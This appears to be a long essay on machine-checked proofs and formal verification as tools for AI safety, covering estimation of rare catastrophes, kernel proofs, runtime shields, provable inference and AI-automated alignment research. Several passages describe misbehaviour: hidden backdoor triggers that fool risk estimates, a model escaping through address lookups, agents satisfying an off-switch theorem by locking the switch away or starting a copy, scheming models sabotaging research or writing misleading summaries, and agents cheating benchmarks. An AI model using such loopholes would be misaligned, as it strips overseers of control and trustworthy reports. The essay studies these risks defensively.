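If an explanation leaves something out, a proof based on it gives a weaker bound that is still true, but an estimate based on it can be wrong. In an example from ARC, a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it.

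But a hidden trigger, present in one input in a billion, could make all three conditions true at once. The probability of each condition would hardly change, and three million samples would have a 99.7% chance of missing the trigger, yet the real risk would be a billion times the estimate. Testers could catch an estimator that returned 0.0001 when the true average was 1 by running the network a few times, but that check doesn't work for rare catastrophes, which are what the estimate is for.

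These explanations also lack anything like a proof checker. ARC does not require the estimator to verify the explanation it receives. Instead, ARC plans to have a second algorithm build the explanation while the network trains, using roughly as much compute as the training itself, and to prove that the estimates are accurate on average over random training runs. That guarantee could be valuable to an honest developer, although the estimates could still be inaccurate for a particular run. It would offer little protection if a dishonest developer supplied both the model and the explanation.

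ARC also wants developers to train models to minimize the estimated risk. Training could lower the estimate by making the model safer, but it could also do so by finding a model for which the estimate is wrong. With a proven upper bound, a low figure guarantees low risk. Winer accepts that the estimator would have to stay accurate under this kind of training, and thinks that watching the training process is necessary. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

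### Prospects after Anthropic's change of direction

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had become more urgent. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents.

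Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two leading teams have decided that pursuing full explanations is not the best use of their time, which is fairly strong evidence that nobody will soon have a full explanation of a frontier model.

The tools they prefer are much further from proof. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions exposed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a description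 can contain false details that don't harm the reconstruction. Lindsey's team uses tools of this kind in its monitors but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Some evidence suggests that networks are easier to interpret than they seemed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, examined 500 randomly chosen units of GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70% of them. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's units. A compact proof would still have to assume the worst about the other 30%, and about whatever the interpreted units do beyond their main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a similar worry, that a unit with a harmless main meaning could play a dangerous role in combination with others.

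ARC's plan doesn't depend on people being able to read the explanations, so Anthropic's decision is only indirect evidence against it. ARC's own results are better evidence, and they don't yet cover a trained network with 432 weights. In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano, who is back leading ARC, describes two bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the network. Overall, he puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

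That is a reasonable bet for a small organisation, given that Christiano also sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. However, a developer cannot plan a release around it. If the bet is going to fail, Christiano thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

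## Proofs about the software and hardware a model runs on

A model can act only through ordinary software. Other programs load its weights, give it text, control which files it can open, carry its messages and record its actions. Programmers write this code for a purpose, and there is far less of it than there are weights in a frontier model. Its correct behavior is also much easier to specify. For example, "the agent changes no file outside its own folder" is already close to a formal rule.

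A proof about this code can also cover every possible model. The theorem holds for any input the code could receive from a model, so it applies even if the model is hostile or hasn't been trained yet.

Suppose an agent may write only inside a folder called /work, and a programmer enforces this by checking that every path the agent requests begins with "/work/". The agent asks for /work/../secrets. In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so the request passes the check but leads to /secrets. An attempt to prove that the program enforces the rule would fail, because the start of a path does not determine where it leads. If the programmer works out the final location first and then checks it, the proof succeeds, as long as nothing changes between the check and the write. But an agent that can run a second program might swap a folder for a link to /secrets between the two steps. To prevent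 this, the operating system has to make the check and the write a single step.

### The cost of seL4

A proof about the file check guarantees little if the operating system has a flaw that lets the agent avoid the check. In 2009, seL4 became the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof of correctness. Its specification describes what each request to the kernel should do, and the proof shows that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow.

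The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, whereas designing and writing the kernel took about two. Almost half of the proof effort went into tools and theories that others could reuse. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144.

Later proofs about seL4 are more directly useful for containing AI. They show that a program on seL4 can change a piece of memory only if it holds a capability, a kind of permission that it cannot forge. In a correctly configured system, an agent in one compartment therefore can't alter the monitor in another, whatever code it runs.

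Some evidence suggests that this kind of software resists real attackers. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded software built with formal methods into a helicopter's flight computer in about 2015 and invited expert hackers to break in. They tried repeatedly and never gained control. One contest can't show that no attack exists, but hackers with that much access usually succeed. The same programme also used seL4.

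The difficulty was the amount of work required. Linux, which runs most AI data centres, has about 40 million lines of code. Proving it correct at seL4's rate would take some 90,000 person-years, even if each line were no harder to verify in a large system than in a small one.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, showed that AI can do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

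OSS-Fuzz was a clever choice because it supplies something close to a specification. Each of its tests is a short program that passes arbitrary data to a library and watches for a crash. Claude turned such tests into mathematical statements, roughly of the form

> For **every** input that meets the stated conditions, the compiled program runs without crashing.

РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, says that Claude proved statements about 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a library. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 in a typical proof. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed them, so nobody had to read them or trust Claude's reasoning.

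A typical proof was therefore about three times as long as the original proof for the whole of seL4, although "does not crash" is a much weaker property than "does what the specification describes". Length matters little when a machine checks the proof, but nobody will learn much from reading 600,000 lines. Wentworth valued proof mainly as a sign that people understood a system, and these proofs aren't evidence of that.

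The work exposed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, and Claude corrected bugs and proved the repaired code safe. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with almost 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers would be very unlikely to find it, because they usually keep inputs small so that they can try more of them. Another bug depended on the order of a program's operations on its open files. A counter in a decompression routine could drop below zero and cause the program to write outside its allotted memory. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

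Claude wrote its proofs about instructions for RISC-V processors, not about the source code. The proofs therefore rely on a correct mathematical description of the processor instead of a correct compiler. For a separate RISC-V project, the Ethereum Foundation lists what people still have to trust, including the official description of the instruction set, the tools that translate it for the proof checker, and the theorem statements.

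Anthropic's guarantees cover only the properties and inputs specified in each proof, and they depend on that proof's assumptions. The programs were single-threaded (they did one thing at a time) and statically linked (all their code was in one file). They ran in a simplified model of Linux. Most AI servers use other types of processor, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the proofs don't transfer automatically. The bug fixes help users of those processors too, because they change the source code.

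The restriction to one thread matters more for AI, because the software that serves a large model handles many requests at once on many chips. Proofs about such software are possible but harder. A recent machine-checked proof about the compiled code of xv6, a small teaching kernel, covers eight processor cores running together, devices that write directly to memory, and power cuts. seL4's proofs assume that such devices behave correctly. Nobody has yet produced a similar proof for a complete system that serves a frontier model.

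### Where the specifications come from

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, specifications become the limiting factor. An Anthropic experiment gives a rough measure of how much a specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 old logic bugs, which make a program break one of its own rules without necessarily crashing. Claude Mythos 5 had to find inputs that triggered each bug, given either the source code alone or the source code and a statement of the rule.

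| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Writing an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

When the model had a description of what the code was supposed to do, it found nearly all the bugs. With informal proofs, it went from missing most of them to missing none. Memorization may have raised the scores, since some recent Claude models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. This affects the comparison between the columns less, because both used the same model and bugs.

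OSS-Fuzz had ready-made tests for "does not crash", but most other properties have none, which is the problem Mike Dodds described. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that the companies now building AI to verify software face the same problem. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who helped develop Reluplex, co-founded one of these companies, &Truth.

Developers could ask AI to write the specifications too. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, wants more ambitious verification but has urged caution about AI-written specifications. His caution seems right, because an AI that must produce a program, a specification and a proof can make its job easier by weakening the specification, and a proof checker would still accept the result. The AI could do this by accident, or because training rewarded it for finished proofs.

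One way to test a specification without reading every line of the program is to introduce many small faults into the program and check whether the specification rules out the faulty versions. If a file-access rule still holds after someone deletes the access check, the rule is too weak. This method catches omissions that resemble the deliberate faults, but it won't reveal a type of attack that nobody thought of, so a short specification that several people can debate is still very valuable.

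Irving also co-authored a June 2026 report by RAND, an American research institute, which surveyed 23 specialists in formal methods. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the report examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The answer probably depends on the component. A program that checks digital signatures is small and has a settled specification, and its failure can be disastrous. The software that schedules work on thousands of chips is much larger and changes constantly, and many of its failures only waste money. It makes sense to start with small components that guard something important.

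RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a separate report, applies the same logic to data centres that run finished models. It recommends designing everything from the overall concept down to the circuits with as few features as possible, and using formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. RAND thinks operators could build such centres now with established technology. But the centres would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions also make proof practical, since daily software updates would require new proofs each day.

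### Runtime shields

A runtime shield checks each action before it happens and blocks any that could lead to a forbidden state. It resembles the gatekeeper in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, but engineers can work out in advance which actions to block, so it doesn't need a new proof for each action. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to learning agents in 2018.

A robot on a small grid shows how the method works. On each turn, the robot can stay in place or move one square up, down, left or right. If it is on a slide, it moves one square to the right whatever it tries to do.

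| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **B** | floor | slide | slide | pit |
| **C** | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The robot must never enter the pit. It isn't enough to block moves into B4, because a robot on B3 will slide into the pit anyway. The shield's designer instead builds a list of unsafe squares:

1. Put the pit, B4, on the list.
2. Add any square from which every choice leads to a square on the list. This adds B3.
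3. Repeat. This adds B2, which leads only to B3.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing. A robot on B1 can stay there, so B1 is safe.

The shield then blocks every move into B2, B3 or B4. The proof is by induction. The robot starts on one of the other nine squares, and every move the shield permits keeps it on those nine. It always has a permitted move because it can stay still. The robot therefore never reaches the pit, whether a language model or a random number generator chooses its moves.

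All of this depends on the grid being right. Suppose a leak makes A2 slippery, so that a robot there slides down to B2. The shield permits the move to A2, and the robot ends up in the pit three turns later. The designer could allow for leaks by assuming that any square in row A might send the robot down a row. This would make the robot safer but limit what it can do, because A2, A3 and A4 would join the list and leave it six squares instead of nine.

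The list also gets long quickly. The grid has 12 states, but a system described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion. Engineers therefore keep a shield's model small by leaving out anything that doesn't affect the rule.

A shield for an AI agent on a computer may need only two states. To keep confidential data from leaving the machine, the shield records whether the agent has read a confidential file. It allows messages until then and blocks them all afterwards. The program is short and easy to prove correct, but its world model has to include every action that sends data. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's models got out through the system that looks up internet addresses. A shield whose designers had classed address lookups as harmless would have allowed this. The shield also needs protection from the agent, which a kernel like seL4 could help provide.

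### Programs and chips that demand a proof

A shield checks a program's actions while it runs, whereas proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s, allows the program to be checked before it starts. Suppose a stranger sends a computer a program that adds up a list of *n* numbers, and the computer lets programs read only their own data.

1. The computer works out from the code what would have to be true for the program to obey the rule. Here, the position *i* must satisfy 0 ≤ *i* < *n* whenever the program reads the number at position *i*.
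2. The stranger supplies a proof of this. The position starts at 0 and goes up by one each time, and the loop stops when it reaches *n*.
3. A proof checker on the computer confirms the proof, and only then does the program run.

If someone tampers with the program so that it also reads position *n*, the computer derives a new condition, *n* < *n*, which is false and has no proof. The scheme doesn't require trust in the stranger. A digital signature, by contrast, shows only who approved a program, and honest companies often sign programs with bugs.

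Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this check into hardware. Under what they call provable contracts, a chip, drone or laboratory machine would check for a proof or valid signature before each action, and its circuits would make it physically unable to act without one. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by specifying a voting procedure. They describe how such machines could stop a terrorist group from making a virus, since the group would have to get past every one of several barriers. The AI would not release a design without a proof that the design was safe, the data centre would not run an uncertified AI, the DNA synthesiser would not fill the order, and the drones would not take off.

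Several of those proofs need a definition of "safe for humans", which raises all the same difficulties as DNA screening. A chip that runs only approved programs is more practical, but it still needs a good criterion for approval. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a claim that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A theorem that no missile launches without the right code could have been true throughout those years, but it would not have protected anyone from a person who guessed the code.

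Chip designers already try to block unapproved software with a root of trust, a small component that checks software before the rest of the chip runs it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia created Caliptra, an open-source root of trust design for data-centre chips. In the same research that tested Claude on old bugs, Anthropic found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let the root of trust run software it had not verified. The researchers also found a bug in Linux's eBPF verifier, which screens kernel extensions.

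These flaws are a good argument for proving such components correct, since each has a small job and a clear rule. They are also a reason to be wary of the terms "verified" and "root of trust" when the component that does the checking has not itself been verified. A proof about a chip's design would not show whether the factory followed that design, or whether someone with physical access could make the chip skip a check by interfering with its voltage.

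A hardware rule works only if it covers enough of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard that every maker of sufficiently powerful chips would have to follow. Chips already in use don't have the check, and a government that wanted an exception could make its own chips without it. Achieving enough coverage therefore depends on treaties and inspections, which no theorem can replace.

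### Proof of which model answered

Even if a developer has tested or verified a model, a remote user can't tell whether a reply is that model's actual output. The developer might have substituted a cheaper model, or an intruder might have altered the reply before it reached the user. An outside evaluator has a similar problem, because the developer could serve the public a different model from the one it submitted for testing.

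FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and outside collaborators, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the operator first publishes a commitment, a kind of tamper-proof fingerprint of the weights. Each proof then shows that the reply came from the committed weights, without revealing them.

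The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Making the commitment took about 39 minutes, and one commitment is enough for about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. The main drawback is that producing proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

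An auditor could reduce the computation needed by picking a random sample of replies after the company has sent them, and asking for proofs of only those. If the company had substituted another model in at least 1% of cases, 300 random checks would catch it with about 95% probability, by the rule of three. The company would have to keep records of every request, and the proof would have to round numbers exactly as the model that served the reply did.

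FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean. The team proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the security theorem covers, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. The prover, which is the program that produces the proofs, has not been formally verified. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights. Anthropic doesn't promise that the research paper, the Lean description and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

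The guarantee is about identity. If the committed model has a backdoor, FlashProve will faithfully prove that the backdoored model wrote the reply.

### Correct infrastructure and bad aims

A proof about the surrounding software can show that a model stays within certain limits, but not what it tries to do within them. Suppose a company proves that its coding agent can do nothing except read one project and propose changes to it. A model with bad aims could obey this rule and still propose a change with a subtle security hole, which a tired reviewer accepts. The kernel, the shield and the hardware would have worked correctly. To rule out the hole by proof, someone would have to specify what the new code should do, and proofs about the infrastructure don't include that specification.

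The limits are still worth having because some of the worst outcomes, such as theft of a model's weights, require a model to break them. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes. If a verified program lets at most one gigabyte a day out of a data centre, copying the weights through that connection would take about five and a half years. The limit applies whoever is trying to take the weights, and it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the model's goals. Compression might cut the time several-fold, and someone could still carry a disk out of the building.

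Proofs about infrastructure don't help with harm that fits into a few words. A model that advises a minister or a bank can do damage with a short message, and a filter that blocked every short message would make the model useless. These proofs are therefore strongest when a model's permitted actions are narrow and other software can check the results, and much weaker when the model is allowed to give advice that people will follow.

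## Machine-checked proofs in alignment research done by AI

If an AI company uses a model to research how to train its successor safely and acts on the results, a hidden flaw in the research could affect every later system. Locking down the software around the model doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't make the research correct.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work directly and judging whoever produced it. People usually do some of both. A manager who reviews an employee's code might catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that the employee hid on purpose, so the review is enough only if the manager also has reason to trust the employee. People often lack such a reason with AI, because a model might be scheming, meaning that it secretly works towards gaining power, and might sabotage the research it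 hands over.

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so nobody needs to trust the author. The website pequalnp.com depends on this. It divides work on P versus NP (the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) into small lemmas. Infobae's *Crean una herramienta matemática que funciona en tiempo real resolviendo problemas* (2026) explains that anyone can connect an AI agent and receive a lemma to prove. The site accepts a proof if Lean confirms it, no steps are left out, and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, regardless of who owns the agent or what its instructions were. So far the agents have proved only basic lemmas.

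However, a checker can't make a model try. Carlsmith points out that a scheming model might withhold good research even when people could recognise it. Suppose a developer asks a model to prove either that a design is safe or that it has a flaw, and the model reports that it found neither proof. The developer can ask other models, but if they all fail too, the design could still be unsafe.

### What AI proved in autumn 2026

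Accepting proofs from untrusted AI is useful only if AI can find proofs that people want. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help with his five-year project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Months later, de Moura says, AI wrote out the proof in 11 days. He also recalls that when he worked at Microsoft, proving that a program had no bugs cost ten times as much as writing it.

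AI has also proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. In September, OpenAI published a proof by its AI agents that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The Lean version of the proof has hundreds of thousands of lines, and volunteers confirmed it with checkers they had written.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

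Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 × 20 table, each combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both proofs have Lean versions and that three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's.

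AI can therefore prove some very hard theorems. But mathematicians had stated each of these problems many years before AI solved it. Alignment researchers usually have to work out for themselves what statement to prove.

### What people still have to check

The day after Alpöge's release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the Riemann proof. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, covers four points:

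1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The files compile. Dozens of people ran them and got the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that the files prove is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it.

Computers did nearly all of the last three. The project produced 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and reading them at ten minutes a page would take a person about 20 years of full-time work. One checker accepted the exported proof in about three minutes. The first point needed human judgement, but the statement is only a few lines long, plus the definitions it relies on.

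Those few lines matter a great deal. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) warns that Lean would also accept a proof of a misstated theorem, which would settle nothing about the real hypothesis. For example, the zeta function of a complex number *s* is often introduced as the sum

> 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Someone might therefore write the hypothesis as "wherever this sum has a value and that value is zero, the real part of *s* is ½". This reasonable-looking statement has a short proof, because the sum has a value only when the real part of *s* is above 1, and it is never zero there. The theorem is true because it covers no zeros. The actual hypothesis concerns an extension of the function to other values of *s*.

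Alignment theorems can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer wants an agent that people can always switch off, and an AI proves this:

> In every run, if someone presses the off switch at time *t*, the agent takes no action after time *t*.

An agent that locks the switch in a cupboard satisfies the statement, because nobody ever presses the switch. If "action" is defined as a command from the agent's own program, the agent can also satisfy the statement by starting a copy of itself before the switch is pressed and letting the copy continue.

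The assumptions can also contain mistakes. If the theorem assumes that the switch's signal always arrives, it doesn't apply to an agent that cuts the wire. Two assumptions can contradict each other, for example if one is that an operator can always reach the switch and the other is that nobody can enter the building. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker would accept a proof that the agent is safe and also a proof that it is dangerous. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, but the list leaves out assumptions in the theorem's own "if" clause, so somebody has to read the theorem to check those.

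One good precaution is for people to write the statement themselves, in a file that the AI can't change, and have a program compare it with what the AI proved, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did. Another is to demand extra theorems that would be false if the statement had a loophole. For example, requiring a proof that "at every moment, the operator is able to press the switch" would expose the agent with the cupboard. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, did something similar with the Riemann proof by checking whether it also gives other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which it probably wouldn't if a definition were wrong.

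Even a correct formal statement may not be the one people wanted, and a proof checker cannot decide which statement is the right one. Superinteressante reports a dispute about whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, which lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid, answers the original question. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a stronger result, a proof of blowup with no outside force.

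The checker also needs scrutiny, particularly if the proof's author may be hostile. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with the check. The communities therefore ran their checkers on an export that contains only the proof. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, someone also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got an export identical in all 61.5 billion bytes.

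Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that separately written versions of Lean's kernel are unlikely to share a bug. This is reassuring about accidental errors but less so about deliberate attacks, since a second checker also accepted one of the bogus proofs that came to light in August. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. This is a much better defence, though it still relies on the consistency of set theory and on the computer that runs the checker, both of which are far easier to trust than an unfamiliar AI.

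### Research that no proof checker can judge

Most alignment research doesn't consist of theorems. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, they check whether a clear measurement improved.
- In "normal science", they rely on experiments and mathematics.
- In "conceptual research", they can only think about the work and argue.

Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people have strong, well-established ways of evaluating it. Some alignment theory would benefit from machine checking now. In the first version of the 2025 debate protocol, the main theorem contained an error that would have stopped the proof from going through in Lean.

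Other work contains theorems but is still mainly conceptual, and Carlsmith gives logical induction as one example. A proof checker can confirm what follows from logical induction's condition on traders, but not whether that condition is a good definition of reasonable belief. Strategies, safety cases and predictions about how future AI might fail are even harder to check. People have a poor record of settling such questions, as philosophy and political debate show.

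Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting safe work from a model that may be scheming when people can test the work or check it formally. He would automate experimental research first, then use it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent physics results out of a model's training data and see whether non-specialists can reach them with its help.

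*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) shows how well AI can do when it has a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten measurable faults to fix in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks.

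For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which drops sharply when a method neglects any one benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison is uneven because the 28 human participants had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

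The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If random error typically shifts a score by two points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about five points better than it is. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Repeated attempts can't defeat a sound proof checker, because it rejects every purported proof of a false theorem.

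Benchmarks also miss side effects. The models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The study's safeguard allowed this because its samples were too small to detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. The agents also can't work on a fault if nobody has built a benchmark for it, perhaps because the fault is new.

Judging which research is worth doing is much harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments in which experienced researchers clearly preferred one to the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Flipping a coin for each pair would give a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model scored only at the top of the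 range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The human judgements used as the standard are also unreliable. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%. After discussion, it rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held judgements, and to 77% when they also required a large difference in scores. One reader of *TASTE* objected that people seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. Both might have done better with more effort. Still, less than three months before AI settled VP ≠ VNP in mathematics, some of the best models could not reliably tell which of two safety experiments experts would prefer.

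### Proofs that nobody understands

Wentworth valued proofs mainly as a sign that people understood a system. That sign has become unreliable, because the Riemann proof shows that a correct proof can exist before anyone understands it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of its arguments either, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). AI proofs can come with explanations, though. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* reports that Claude also wrote a 70-page paper explaining its proof of VP ≠ VNP.

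Suppose an AI produced 17 million lines of Lean proving that a control program never lets an agent disable its off switch. If the theorem's statement and assumptions were right, the guarantee would be as strong as if the proof were one page long. Engineers could use the result without reading the proof, as they can with Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries.

The opacity would matter more if the statement had a mistake in it. A readable proof about the agent with the cupboard would include a step like "nobody ever presses the switch, so there is nothing more to prove", and most readers would see the problem immediately. In 17 million lines, that step would be almost impossible to find. People often discover that they have tried to prove the wrong statement when the proof is suspiciously easy, and they lose that warning if they never look at how the proof works.

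An opaque proof would also make it harder to know what to do when an assumption failed. An engineer who understood the certificate for the overheating machine could look for a new one that allowed for the temperature of the room. Without that understanding, the engineer would know only that the guarantee no longer applied. The AI could try to prove the theorem again from weaker assumptions, which might be quick, but people would still have to choose those assumptions.

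Understanding a proof also lets researchers build on the result. In the 1960s Gregory Freiman proved an important theorem about adding sets of numbers, but the proof was so hard to follow that nobody was completely sure it was right. In Quanta Magazine's *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says the theorem had less impact than it might have until Imre Ruzsa found a much clearer proof in the 1990s. Checking Freiman's proof in Lean could have removed the doubt about it, but the proof would still have been hard to learn from.

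AI may be able to shorten that wait. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, worked with AI on a 1965 conjecture about rearranging objects by swapping neighbours. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) reports that their first proof was about 150 pages long, with more than 100,000 lines of Lean. In September 2026 Verhoeff asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start again from scratch. Within a few hours it produced two new ideas, which led to a proof of under 30 pages and about 35,000 lines of Lean.

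People can safely delegate this kind of simplification even to an AI they distrust, because Lean can confirm that each shorter version still proves the same theorem. But Lean doesn't check the AI's explanation of the proof in ordinary language, so people can't safely rely on that explanation. A scheming model could attach a misleading summary to a valid proof, for example by describing the off-switch theorem as a guarantee that people can always stop the agent.
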